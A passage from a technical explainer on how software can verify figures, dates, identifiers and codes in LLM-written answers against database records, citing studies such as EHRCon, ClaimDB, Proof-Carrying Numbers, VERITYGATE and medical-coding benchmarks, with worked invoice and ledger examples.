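| 2271 | Norlund Cooling | hire of a cooling unit | $4,800 | paid 20 March |

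A common way to score names is to count the pairs of neighbouring characters they share, including pairs with a space. If no pair occurs twice in a name, the score is:

similarity = shared pairs / √(pairs in the first name × pairs in the second name)

"Norland Cooling" has 14 pairs of adjacent characters, counting the space. It shares 12 with "Norlund Cooling", which also has 14, so the score is 12 / √(14 × 14) = 0.86. It shares 7 with "Norland Refrigeration", which has 20, so the score is 7 / √(14 × 20) = 0.42. The software picks Norlund Cooling because its score is higher.

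If the model used the same search to find its answer, it read Norlund's row too. The amount, status and date then all match, and the manager is wrongly told that the company has paid for the compressor. If the model had read the right row and answered "unpaid", the same bad link would have caused a false alarm. The amount would have exposed the bad link if Norlund's invoice had been for $3,150.

A list of trading names would help here, because "Norland Cooling" would then match supplier 2217 exactly. For the same reason, the search tool in EHRCon added abbreviations and brand names before scoring, so that "Tylenol" could lead to acetaminophen. A rule to stop when two names score almost the same wouldn't help, because 0.86 and 0.42 are far apart.

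An identifier avoids the problem of similar names, but only if it is the right one. If the model writes 2271 instead of 2217, the lookup returns Norlund's row again, and the amount still matches. If the system already has the compressor invoice open, ordinary code should pass on its identifier so that the model doesn't have to write it.

### Keeping claims about one thing together

A system that links each claim to a record separately can verify different parts of a passage against different records. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found this problem in biographies. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. FActScore, a widely used factuality score, gave the paragraph 100% because it checks each fact against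 the whole of Wikipedia.

To fix this, Chiang and Lee group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, find the Wikipedia entry that best fits the group, and check the whole group against only that entry. With this method, the score for a biography that mixed three men called John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. The models date from 2023, but newer models don't remove the weakness because it was in the scoring method.

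Grouping would catch an answer that combined Norland's invoice number with Norlund's payment date, but not the answer in the example, where every claim points to the same wrong supplier.

### Choosing the time and the version

The choice of record also depends on time. In EHRCon, a note with an exact time had to match a record with the same time. For a vague phrase such as "around the time of patient admission", the annotators accepted records from a day either side. If a discharge summary gave no time, they searched records from the whole hospital stay.

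About 56% of the discrepancies in EHRCon concerned time, and 58% of those involved a difference of one hour. One-hour differences therefore made up about a third (32%) of all discrepancies, and Kwon and colleagues suspect that the hospital's software caused some of them. A wider time window would remove many of these mismatches, but it would also let a claim match a different measurement. For example, a claim that a patient's heart rate was 80 at one o'clock could match a reading of 80 from noon, which isn't evidence for the claim.

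Records can also change between when the model reads them and when the software checks its answer. Suppose the model reads at 9:00 that the compressor invoice is unpaid, the company pays it at 11:00, and the check runs at noon. The claim fails against the noon data, even though the model read the row correctly. Using a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) from 9:00 would let the claim pass, but the claim would be out of date.

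The version to use depends on the purpose of the check. Comparing the answer with the 9:00 snapshot shows whether it matches the data the model was given, while comparing it with the noon data shows whether someone can still act on it. A system should run both checks for a payment, so it needs to store the time or version number of every record it gives the model.

### Letting a model write the query

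Some claims can't be checked against a single record. To check "our five smallest suppliers sent fewer invoices this year", software has to combine thousands of rows, and a model usually has to write the query.

Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on claims of this kind in *CLAIMDB*, a benchmark built on 80 real databases. Each claim comes with an average of 11 tables and 4.5 million records, far more than a model can read at once. The team took questions that already had tested database queries, ran the queries and had GPT-5 write claims from the answers. The correct verdict for each claim is supported, contradicted or not enough information. The models could run up to 20 queries per claim.

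OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was the most accurate, scoring 83% on about 1,000 test claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81% and Gemini 3 Flash 80%, but 17 of the 30 models scored below 55%. Guessing would give about 33%, and GPT-5 mini got only 37% without access to the databases. All 30 were small or low-cost, so larger and newer models would probably do better.

The results for each verdict are more useful to a designer than the overall score. These are GPT-5 mini's:

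| Verdict | Share of such claims that received this verdict | Share of these verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 75% | 88% |
| Contradicted | 95% | 71% |
| Not enough information | 78% | 96% |

In the test, GPT-5 mini almost never answered "not enough information" when there was enough data to settle a claim, so it must have labelled nearly all the true claims it got wrong as contradicted. The test had equal numbers of each kind of claim, but most claims in a working system are true. If 90 of 100 claims were true and 10 were false, the model would, at the same rates, report about 22 true claims and 9 or 10 false ones as contradicted. Most of its alarms would be false, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

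Models also differed in how often they answered that the data couldn't settle a claim. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a definite verdict on many claims that the data couldn't settle. Alibaba's Qwen3 made the opposite error, answering "not enough information" for about half of the claims that the data could settle.

Theologitis and colleagues attribute the best models' failures mainly to faulty reasoning about the data, since 93% of GPT-5 mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ran and returned results. A query that joins the wrong tables or leaves out a year still returns a number, which may match the claim. The best models averaged about four to eight queries per claim, and accuracy tended to be lower for models that used many more or many fewer.

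Familiarity with the database helps too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the table and column names in the hospital database with unfamiliar ones, EHR-Inspector's combined score for precision and recall fell from 74% to 70%. A company whose tables have cryptic names should therefore test a model on those tables before relying on published scores.

### "No record found" is different from "contradicted"

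A claim is contradicted when the software has found the right record and that record holds a different value. "No record found" means only that a search returned nothing. The model may have invented the invoice, but a clerk may also not have entered it yet, the database may not cover that kind of invoice, or the search may have failed. In samples of EHR-Inspector's errors, the most frequent fault with every model was stopping the search too soon.

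In EHRCon, Kwon and colleagues used the label "inconsistent" for both wrong values and missing rows. For example, annotators applied it when a note mentioned high blood pressure and the tables had no such diagnosis. One label is enough for a study that looks for discrepancies and treats neither the notes nor the tables as the truth, but it is a poor basis for action because a wrong value and a missing row need different responses.

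The "not enough information" verdict in ClaimDB covers opinions, what-if claims and topics that no table deals with, such as how many families in a town teach their children at home. It doesn't cover an invoice that should be in the table but is missing, so a model could score well on ClaimDB and still treat every missing invoice as a false one.

When a search found nothing, the EHRCon annotators removed its conditions one at a time. Suppose a search for a $4,800 invoice from supplier 2217 dated 14 March finds nothing. The same search without the date finds the compressor invoice, which is dated 15 March, so the claim has the wrong date.

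Removing the amount instead might return the supplier's $480 invoice for filters. If the software treated that invoice as the matching record, it would report that the amount is wrong when the invoice is actually missing. It should therefore keep whatever identifies the invoice, preferably its number, and relax only the other conditions.

| Search result | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| The right record, with a different value | Block the claim or send it to a person, and show both values |
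| Several possible records | Ask for an identifier, and don't pick the record that happens to match |
| No record, in a table that should be complete | Search again with looser conditions, then hold the claim as probably wrong or not yet recorded |
| No record, because the database doesn't cover the subject | Mark the claim as unchecked and look for another source |

To tell the last two cases apart, the system needs information about which tables are complete, and for what period. If a company has closed its books for March, a missing row for a March payment is strong evidence that the company never made the payment. A missing row is very weak evidence about a payment supposedly made this morning, because the payment may not have been recorded yet.

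## Comparing values: matching rules and the errors they catch

Once the software has linked a claim to a record, it needs a rule to decide whether the two values match. Suppose the record gives a country's growth as 5.7% and the model writes "6%". Someone comparing two forecasts would want a warning, but someone skimming a headline probably wouldn't.

### Four matching rules

Proof-Carrying Numbers, the World Bank protocol behind the marks in the display, leaves this choice to whoever sets up the system or publishes the data. Solatorio defines four rules. In the formulas, "shown" is the figure in the model's text after conversion to the record's unit, and "stored" is the value in the record.

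- **Exact:** shown = stored
- **Rounded:** round(shown, d) = round(stored, d), where d is the number of decimal places
- **Alias:** shown × s = stored, for some s on a list of permitted scales, such as 1,000 for "thousand"
- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** |shown − stored| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |stored|), and the text contains a word such as "about". Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a relative one.

A system can permit several rules at once, and a figure passes if it satisfies any of them.

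In Solatorio's example, the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%, and the model writes 6. If the system permits rounding to whole numbers, the figure passes because 5.7 rounds to 6. If the system compares values to one decimal place, the figure fails because 6.0 and 5.7 differ. Elsewhere in the paper, Solatorio uses the same pair of numbers to illustrate a model's error. The two uses are consistent because whether 6% is an error depends on how much precision the reader needs.

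The rounded rule can accept wrong values because it rounds both the stored value and the value in the text. With d = 0 and a stored value of 5.7, "6.4%" passes because both numbers round to 6. A safer version rounds only the stored value, to as many decimal places as the text shows. Then "6%" still passes, but "6.4%" and "6.0%" fail because the stored value to one decimal place is 5.7.

This version would also avoid a false alarm in Solatorio's demonstration. The World Bank's database holds the growth rate as 5.69201612823412. The model sensibly rounded this to 5.69%, but the demonstration used the exact rule, so the software attached a warning. When a database holds unrounded statistics, an exact rule would flag almost every figure written in a readable form.

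The alias rule can also accept a wrong value. The formula matches "4.8 thousand" to 4,800 because 4.8 × 1,000 = 4,800, but it also matches a plain "4.8" to 4,800. The software should apply a scale only when the text contains the word for it.

For the tolerance rule, suppose δ is $50 and ρ is 1%. The margin for the $4,800 compressor is max(50, 48) = $50, so "about $4,840" passes and "$4,840" doesn't. The margin for the $480 invoice for filters is also $50, which is more than 10% of the amount. For a $480,000 machine, the margin is $4,800. The fixed margin δ therefore applies to small amounts, and a designer thinking only of large ones can easily set it too high.

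Requiring a qualifier seems sensible given the false alarms in a system that checks answers about companies' financial filings (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, *FinGround*). Hedged wording such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of them. Another 31% involved figures that a company had later restated. No matching rule can fix those, because the problem is which version of the record to use.

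The same system was weakest on errors that were nearly right. It caught about 90% of unsupported claims overall, but only 71% when the wrong value was within 5% of the true one. The system uses a small language model to judge claims, but ordinary code can tell 4,812 from 4,821 once it has both numbers, so a model is a poor choice for comparing two extracted values.

Code with a generous tolerance would also miss that error. Guo and colleagues allow a difference of 0.5% when their system recalculates a ratio, to allow for rounding. On an invoice for $4,812, the same tolerance would be about $24, so $4,821 would pass. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses, a match to one decimal place for economic growth, and a tolerance for figures in journalism. Invoices need exact equality too.

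### What the mark guarantees

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. Soundness means that the software marks a figure as verified only if some record matches it under the permitted rules. Failing closed means that every other figure stays unmarked, including one whose identifier leads to no record. The proofs are very short because both results follow almost directly from how the software assigns marks, which is a strength because it leaves little room for error.

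Suppose the model writes "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7% in 2024" and attaches the identifier of the growth record. The record names its indicator, country and year, but none of the four formulas uses them. The sentence gets the mark because the value matches. "The economy shrank by 5.7%" and "The economy grew by 5.7% in 2019" would also get it, because the first is wrong only in the verb and the second only in the year.

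None of this contradicts the soundness result, which guarantees only that a matching record exists. Readers can open the details behind the mark and see that the record is about growth, but few will do that for every figure in a long answer.

A stricter rule would also compare the rest of the claim. For numerical claims, Guo and colleagues' system extracts the value, unit, period and entity, and looks for a table cell that fits all four. Comparing the indicator too would catch the error in the inflation sentence. But the software would then have to recognise that "prices rose by" refers to inflation, so some errors would occur in extraction instead of comparison. Where the wording doesn't matter much, it is simpler for code to print the record's label beside the number.

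Solatorio supports the protocol with proofs and a demonstration but gives no error rates, and calls for further testing of how reliably models attach identifiers.

### A number's own field or a list of allowed numbers

A looser check tests only whether a number appears somewhere in the source. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts measurements of perovskite solar cells from scientific papers. After each extraction, software searches the paper for the number. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts "21.3", "21.30", "21%" or "0.213", and it deletes the value if it finds none of these. This should remove most invented numbers. But if the paper mentions that the laboratory's humidity was 21%, an invented efficiency of 21.3% would pass the check.

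The same weakness affects a check against a list of allowed numbers. Suppose a company pays supplier 2217 a monthly fee of $350 for servicing and supplier 2271 a monthly fee of $290 for equipment hire. The model swaps them:

| Supplier | Fee in the database | Fee in the model's text | Compared with the supplier's own fee | Compared with the list {290, 350} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2217 | $350 | $290 | mismatch | match |
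| 2271 | $290 | $350 | mismatch | match |

Both claims are wrong, but both pass the check against the list. A list that code compiles from all the rows always includes a value taken from the wrong row, so a match is no evidence against a swap, and a longer list wouldn't help.

Models do make this kind of mistake. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized models a table and a question, and checked whether their responses cited a wrong value or left out a required one. In one example, the model mistook the name of the organisation that gave an award for the name of the award itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made at least one such error in 14% of its responses on a general set of table questions and in 34% on questions about company finances. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the general set was 6%. Telling Qwen3-8B to use only exact values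 from the table reduced its rate from 14.0% to 12.5%.

These rates include omissions, which comparing values cannot catch. They also come from another model's judgments, which were right about 93% of the time when people checked them. Larger and newer models probably make these errors less often. Still, Yang and colleagues found that 47% of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses on the general questions ended in the right answer, so a company that tests only final answers will underestimate how often responses are faulty.

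Comparing a number with its own field can also produce a coincidental match. If every plausible value is equally likely, the chance that a wrong value passes is roughly:

chance of a coincidental match = number of values the rule accepts / number of plausible values

Suppose a patient's heart rate is equally likely to be any of the 41 whole numbers from 60 to 100. Under the exact rule, a wrong record has a 1/41 chance of matching, or about 2%. With a tolerance of 5 beats either way, the rule accepts 11 values, so the chance rises to 11/41, or 27%. Real heart rates cluster near the middle, so the true figures are higher. An amount such as $4,812.37 hardly ever matches by accident, so a match on it is much better evidence that the software has found the right invoice.

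An allowed list accepts more values, so an invented value is more likely to match by chance. If the list contains 20 different whole percentages, about a fifth of the whole percentages a model might invent between 0 and 100 will pass.

The solar-cell system has another numeric test that needs no reference record. A cell's efficiency should equal its current × voltage × fill factor (a ratio that describes the quality of the cell) / the power of the light falling on it. The software checks whether the extracted values fit this formula to within 0.2 percentage points. A misread digit in any value will usually make the check fail. Among entries that models extracted, 99.6% fit the formula, compared with 82.2% of entries that people had typed in from the literature. This difference is weak evidence about accuracy, because the system applies the test to the models' entries as they come in.

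The formula can also miss swapped values. With a current of 25, a voltage of 0.96, a fill factor of 0.75 and a light power of 100, in matching units, the efficiency is 25 × 0.96 × 0.75 / 100 = 18%. If the model puts 0.75 in the voltage field and 0.96 in the fill factor field, the result is still 18% because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Checking each value against its label in the source would catch the swap.

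### Four checks on credit card advice

Sachin Gupta, an independent researcher and the sole author of *VERITYGATE*, used an allowed list for numbers and combined it with three other checks. Ordinary software picks the best one to three credit cards for a household's spending, and an LLM explains the choice. For each claim in the explanation, the model declares which evidence, names and numbers it has used. The software then makes four checks:

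1. **Evidence identifier.** Every identifier must exist in the output of the card-picking software.
2. **Entity.** Every card, spending category or currency must be on an allowed list.
3. **Number.** Every number must be on an allowed list, typically of 80 to 110 entries, and the characters must match exactly. The whole numbers from 0 to 3 always pass.
4. **Claim type.** The claim must cite the right kind of evidence. A comparison of two cards must cite the record of which card wins in a spending category, for example, and a claim that a card is worth its fee must cite the break-even calculation.

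A claim that swaps two values can pass all four checks. One claim in the study puts $2,400 of a household's online spending on an Amazon card and $6,000 on an American Express card. If the model had reversed the amounts, both cards and both numbers would still have been on their lists, and no type rule covers claims about how to divide spending.

Gupta tested three models on the same 150 cases (50 spending profiles, each with three goals), giving them the full evidence and the allowed lists. In a repair pass, the software sends the model up to ten error messages and a request for a corrected set of claims.

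| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number errors before repair | 388 | 182 | 0 |
| Claims failing the number check after one repair pass | 97 | 84 | 1 |
| Claims failing the type check after one repair pass | 652 | 753 | 841 |
| Share of claims that passed all four checks, before and after | 19.7%, 28.0% | 40.1%, 41.3% | 52.1%, 54.3% |
| Passing claims per explanation, before and after | 1.60, 1.74 | 4.29, 3.58 | 7.15, 6.67 |

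The identifier and entity checks caught comparatively few errors. Before repair, GPT-4o-mini had the most identifier errors (6), and no model had more than 47 entity errors.

Sonnet's zero is an impressive result for copying, but it doesn't show that every number was in the right place, because the check can't detect a number that belongs to another card.

The repair pass improved the share of passing claims more than it improved the explanations. Sonnet's share rose by about two percentage points, but its passing claims over the 150 cases fell from about 1,072 (7.15 per case) to 1,000 (6.67 per case). The share rose only because failing claims fell faster, from 985 to 841. For GPT-4o-mini, the share clearly rose, but the small gain in passing claims could be chance. For Llama, the number of passing claims fell by more than chance would explain, but the change in the share could be chance.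 A second repair pass for Sonnet made no clear difference.

Gupta thinks the stronger models became more cautious and dropped claims that they couldn't support. The software may have contributed to the deletions, because it keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims. If a model deletes five good claims along with five failing ones, the software keeps the shorter version.

Nearly all the remaining failures were type-check failures. These 841 failures don't necessarily mean the statements were false, because a claim can be true and still cite the wrong kind of record. The initial failures were also partly due to the first prompt, which didn't specify the evidence each type of claim required. The error messages in the repair pass did specify it, but most of Sonnet's claims of this kind still failed.

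To test whether the type rules were reasonable, Gupta showed three people 25 rejected claims without telling them the rule or that the software had rejected them. In 22 cases, at least two of the three judged the cited evidence a poor basis for the claim. One was more lenient and agreed with the software only 71% of the time. So the rules are strict, but most rejections seem to have been for a real fault in the citation.

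The evaluation covers one application, with computer-generated spending profiles and only three models, the smallest of which dates from 2024. Gupta also didn't compare the explanations with a fixed template filled in by code, which might work just as well for a sentence such as "this card earns $197.64 and has no fee".

### False alarms from formatting

In the number check, "2400.0" doesn't match "2400.00". Gupta asked three people to judge whether the names and numbers in another 25 claims appeared in the evidence. All three said yes for four claims that the software had rejected, and formatting differences like this one were the main reason for the disagreement. An unknown share of GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors are therefore correct numbers in a different format.

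On one claim, all three people found a fault that the software had missed. The text mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't on the allowed list, but the model had declared no names or numbers for that claim, so the software had nothing to compare and passed it. A sensible system would hold a claim with empty fields for review, at least when the text plainly contains a name or number.

The usual way to handle formatting differences is to convert both values to decimal numbers before comparing them, so that "$2,400.00", "2400.0" and "2400" are all equal. But some characters that look like formatting are part of the value. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that reads documents, has a category for lost signs, such as missing minus signs or missing parentheses around negative amounts in accounts. Accountants write a credit of $480 as (480). If the code deletes the parentheses,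 the credit becomes a charge, and if it does the same to the record, the wrong value matches. The code should convert the parentheses to a minus sign first.

Other conversions depend on where the data came from. "1.200" usually means twelve hundred on a German invoice and one point two on an American one. "03/04/2026" is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. The software therefore needs each source's convention to convert these values correctly. Unlike amounts, identifiers should stay as text, because converting them to numbers would make supplier 0217 the same as supplier 217.

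### Numbers and times in hospital summaries

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that applies the same rules to medical records, which are messier data. It checks model-written hospital discharge summaries. The checker splits the summary and the patient's record into small claims, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. It then pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar one from the record and applies fixed rules, without using an LLM.

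Numbers must match exactly. A claim fails if its value or unit differs from the record's for the same entity and attribute. For example, a summary that gives creatinine (a measure of kidney function) as 1.2 mg/dL fails if the record shows 2.1 mg/dL for the same time.

The temporal rule compares the order of events. If the patient comes off a ventilator before moving to the ward in the summary but afterwards in the record, the claim fails. The formula, as Zeba and colleagues write it, tests only order, so a summary that dated every event one day late would pass. A system that needs correct dates has to compare each date with its own field in the record.

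Other rules cover negation, states that can't occur together, treatments that a diagnosis implies, and important events that the summary leaves out.

The team tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. They report a precision of 89%, a recall of 82% and an accuracy of 79%, and count 288 "false positives". A positive here is a claim that the checker passes, so these 288 are wrong claims that got through. The rest of the table follows from the published percentages:

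| | Checker passed it | Checker rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record supports the claim | 2,340 | 502 | 2,842 |
| Record doesn't support it | 288 | 656 | 944 |
| Total | 2,628 | 1,158 | 3,786 |

The checker caught 656 of the 944 unsupported claims (69%). Of the 2,628 claims that passed, 288 (11%) were unsupported, compared with 25% of all claims before the check. But 502 of the 1,158 rejections (43%) were false alarms. With about 11 rejections per summary, a doctor would have to look into nearly five correct claims for each summary.

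The 944 unsupported claims average about nine per summary, which is hard to reconcile with the scores from two clinicians. They gave 65 of the 104 summaries the top score for factual accuracy, which means "fully supported". The clinicians may have overlooked small errors, or the claim-by-claim labels may have been stricter.

Zeba and colleagues also removed one rule at a time to see how much each contributed. Removing the numeric rule hurt performance most, with precision falling to 75% and recall to 66%. A claim must pass every rule, so removing one can let more wrong claims through, which could explain the lower precision, but it can't make a correct claim fail. Solatorio proves the same point for matching rules, where loosening a rule never removes a mark. Recall should therefore have stayed at 82% or risen. Something else must have changed between the runs, so we can't tell from these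 results which rule matters most.

### Which rule catches which error

The errors below can come from a model or from the software that reads a document before the model sees it. *ParseBench-2* includes wrong digits, added and lost minus signs, a column header with the wrong year, and a row of headers shifted one column to the right. Catching most of these errors requires converting the values carefully, then comparing them exactly with the right field. The table's last column gives a common way each error can still be missed.

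| Error | Example | Rule that catches it | How it can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | $4,821 for $4,812 | Exact match with the record's own amount | The rule allows a 0.5% tolerance |
| Wrong sign | A charge of $480 for a credit of (480) | Exact match that keeps the sign | The cleaning code deletes parentheses, or the sign is in a word such as "fell" |
| Wrong unit or scale | 5 g for 5 mg | Conversion of both values to one unit, then an exact match | The rule compares only the digits |
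| Wrong date | 2022 for 2023 | Exact match with the record's own date, after conversion to one format | The rule compares only the value, which was the same in both years |
| Wrong identifier | Supplier 2271 for 2217 | Exact text match with the identifier of the record that the system already has open | The rule tests only whether the identifier exists |
| Swapped values | Two suppliers' fees in each other's place | Match of each value with its own field | The rule uses a list of allowed numbers |

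## Checking categories and codes: why a valid but wrong entry passes

An exact comparison catches a wrong amount because the database already holds the right amount. For a new invoice, the database rarely holds the right account. It usually has only the chart of accounts, a list from which the model has to choose the account that fits. Software can use that list only for a membership check, which tests whether the chosen code is on it.

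Membership checks catch most invented codes. If a company uses 200 of the 10,000 possible four-digit account numbers, a random number fails the check 98% of the time. But a model that picks from the list always passes, even though nearly all of the 200 accounts are wrong for any one invoice. The check can't catch these errors because the database doesn't store the right account for each invoice. If it did, ordinary code could copy the account across, and no model would be needed.

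### The compressor entry, check by check

In double-entry bookkeeping, an entry has at least two lines, and the amounts have to add up to zero. The model's entry for the compressor puts the cost in the wrong place but is otherwise the same as the right one:

| Account | Model's entry | Right entry |
|---|---|---|
| 6300 Repairs | +$4,800 | none |
| 1500 Equipment | none | +$4,800 |
| 2100 Owed to suppliers | −$4,800 | −$4,800 |

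Accounting software commonly runs four kinds of check on such an entry, and the model's version passes all of them:

| Check | Why the entry passes | What the check would need to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6300 has four digits | Nothing would help, because 1500 has four digits too |
| Existence | 6300 is in the chart of accounts | A list of the accounts allowed for this particular invoice |
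| Balance | 4,800 − 4,800 = 0 | Nothing would help, because the sum is the same whichever account holds the cost |
| Cross-field | The rules allow supplier 2217's invoices in both 6300 and 1500 | A stored fact that separates a long-lasting part from a repair |

A cross-field rule states which values may occur together, so it can catch more errors when the database records more facts. Suppose the purchase order for the compressor has a field for the type of item, and the buyer chose "long-life part". A rule that forbids "long-life part" together with "repairs" would stop the entry. But the rule works only because the buyer has already classified the compressor. If the buyer had left the field blank or chosen "spare part", the entry would still pass.

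### Edit rules and permitted combinations

Statistical agencies had this problem long before LLMs, because the answers on a census form are mostly codes. Most automatic editing in official statistics is based on work that Fellegi and Holt published in 1976, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016). In their method, an edit rule specifies a combination of codes that no record may contain. Software can break even a complicated rule into a series of these combinations.

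One of their examples has two rules:

1. Nobody under 15 has ever been married.
2. Nobody who isn't currently married is the spouse of the head of the household.

Rules 1 and 2 together imply a third rule, that nobody under 15 is the spouse of the head of household. A record for someone who is under 15, married and the spouse of the head breaks rule 1. Changing "married" to "single" would satisfy rule 1 but break rule 2. Fellegi and Holt therefore work out the implied rules first, then look for the smallest set of fields that includes at least one field from every broken rule. This record breaks rule 1 and the implied rule. Age is the only field in both, so the method changes the age to 15 or over.

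The new record satisfies every rule but may be false. The person could be a twelve-year-old daughter whose father ticked two wrong boxes, in which case the method has replaced the one right answer. The 2016 paper notes that automatic editing has produced data that differ systematically from data edited by hand.

Implied rules help to find the field to change, but they don't catch any more errors because, as Fellegi and Holt point out, a record that passes all the original rules can't fail an implied one. If a clerk records a divorced woman of 40 as widowed, the record passes both original rules and therefore any rule implied by them.

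The same limit applies to accounts. This grid shows which accounts a company allows for each type of supplier:

| Supplier type | Repairs | Equipment | Stationery | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling contractor | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Office supplier | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Landlord | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

The right entry for the compressor combines the supplier type "cooling contractor" with the account "equipment". If the model picks stationery or rent as the account, the rules catch it. If it picks repairs, the entry passes because the rules permit that combination, which is correct for the same supplier's $350 monthly service. The rule checks only the supplier type and the account, so it can't stop the compressor entry without also stopping the monthly service.

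How much a set of rules catches therefore depends on where the errors fall:

share of wrong codes caught = share of wrong codes that land on forbidden combinations

A model that assigns a compressor to the wrong account is much more likely to choose repairs than rent. If 95 of every 100 errors went to repairs, the rules would miss those 95 and catch the other 5. They would catch two thirds of the errors if these were spread evenly over repairs, stationery and rent.

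### Wrong values inside the normal range

Numbers can have the same problem. Winkler's *Problems with Inliers*, a US Census Bureau paper, defines an inlier as a wrong value that lies inside the normal range of the data. His example is a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. If a machine normally runs between 40 and 90 degrees Celsius, a reading of 60 looks fine even if it is in Fahrenheit (about 16 degrees Celsius). Most automatic checks look for outliers, values far from the rest, so they pass this reading.

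Winkler's usual remedy is to add information until the inlier becomes an outlier. A company's sales figure may look normal among all companies but odd compared with its figure for the previous year, or with the figures of companies in the same branch of industry or of similar size. Without such information, the error is much harder to find.

Inliers can distort results more than their size suggests if they all err in the same direction. In one of Winkler's illustrations, a line fitted to accurate company data has a slope of 1.0. Adding some smaller companies that made systematic reporting errors raises the slope to 1.3, although most of the erroneous points lie among the accurate ones. Similarly, if a model records every replacement part under repairs, each entry looks ordinary, but together they understate the company's equipment.

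### Medical codes

US hospitals and clinics record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, which has about 72,000 billable codes. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code itself, a task on which a lookup table would score 100%. On 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes from the records of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, GPT-4 returned the exact code 33.9% of the time and Google's Gemini Pro 4.8%.

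GPT-4 did much better on codes that doctors use often. For 200 codes drawn in proportion to their use, 78% of its answers had the same meaning as the right code. All the models date from 2023, so the scores are now history, but the way the study sorted the errors is still useful:

- Some codes didn't exist. A membership check catches all of these.
- Some existed but were too vague to bill, like a chapter heading. These made up 12.7% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes. A check against the whole classification would pass them, but a check against the official billing list wouldn't.
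- Some were billable codes for a different condition. They would pass against either list.

Later systems rarely invent codes, at least when the model receives a list to choose from. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on a classification for primary care. A search engine first found likely codes, and the model chose among them. For most models, the rate of non-existent codes was close to zero. The study suggests that including the search results in the prompt kept the rate low, but it didn't test this.

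The models still made mistakes, and only ten of the 33 got an F1 score above 0.85. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1, or 100 as a percentage.) They also rarely answered that no code fitted, and some picked a code even for an unintelligible phrase. A membership check would have passed almost all of these answers. A company that supplies its chart of accounts in the prompt can expect the same check to flag few entries, but that will be little evidence that the model chooses well.

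*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* gives an example of a valid but wrong code. The study covers operations in Germany to remove meningiomas, tumours of the membrane around the brain. The surgeon lifts out a piece of the skull to reach the tumour and later puts it back. The models' most common error was to add a code for cranioplasty, a separate repair of the skull, apparently because the reports described in detail how the surgeon put the bone back. The code exists and belongs to the right part of the body, but a reviewer for the health insurers could challenge the bill.

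In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues at Amazon (2025) looked more closely at wrong codes that sit next to the right one. They had two experts code each of 207 outpatient notes, with a third step to settle disagreements. In one case, a note described pain in the left knee, but the model gave M25.561, the code for the right knee, instead of M25.562. Other near misses mix up the codes for heart disease with and without heart failure.

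To measure near misses, Yuan and colleagues also counted a code as right if it matched the correct one up to two levels above the most detailed level. With a simple prompt, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an F1 of 43.0 on exact matches and 53.8 under this looser rule. Near misses therefore account for about 11 of the 57 points the model lost, or roughly a fifth. Yuan and colleagues fairly call that a substantial portion, but most of the shortfall had other causes. For example, the models added codes for conditions that the doctor only suspected and for symptoms that another diagnosis already explained. In one case, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for a haemoglobin A1c test and gave the patient a code for diabetes.

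The looser matching rule, which treats the codes for the left and right knee as equal, makes sense for studying a model but not for paying a bill. Treating the two codes as equal in billing is a serious mistake, just as operating on the wrong knee would be.

### Ledger entries and company reports

The closest experiment to the compressor entry is by Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*. They gave five small open models the balance sheets of large companies such as Airbus and SAP, and asked each model to invent a business event that would change the company's ability to pay its short-term debts, then write the ledger entry. For example, if a company sells a flat for €500, the entry takes €500 off long-term assets and adds it to cash.

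The models wrote their entries in Beancount, a text format for ledgers. Its compiler, the program that reads the entries, rejects unknown accounts and entries that don't add up to zero. An expert then checked whether the entries that passed matched the events. The published percentages convert to these counts for the 300 samples in the review:

| Result | Samples |
|---|---|
| The model wrote no entry | 120 |
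| The account wasn't in the balance sheet | 53 |
| The lines didn't add up to zero | 70 |
| The entry passed the compiler but was wrong | 32 |
| The entry passed the compiler and was right | 25 |

The compiler caught 123 of the 155 wrong entries (79%). The other 32 made up 56% of the 57 entries that passed, so an accountant who relied on the compiler would have accepted more wrong entries than correct ones.

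Those rates won't carry over to current models. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out in 2023 and 2024, and the two designed for programming produced none of the entries. Some of the events also made no business sense, so the right entry wasn't always clear. A better model would write fewer entries that fail to balance, and probably fewer that pass but are wrong. The study's counts don't show which kind of error would fall faster, so a high pass rate from a newer model doesn't establish that its accounts are right.

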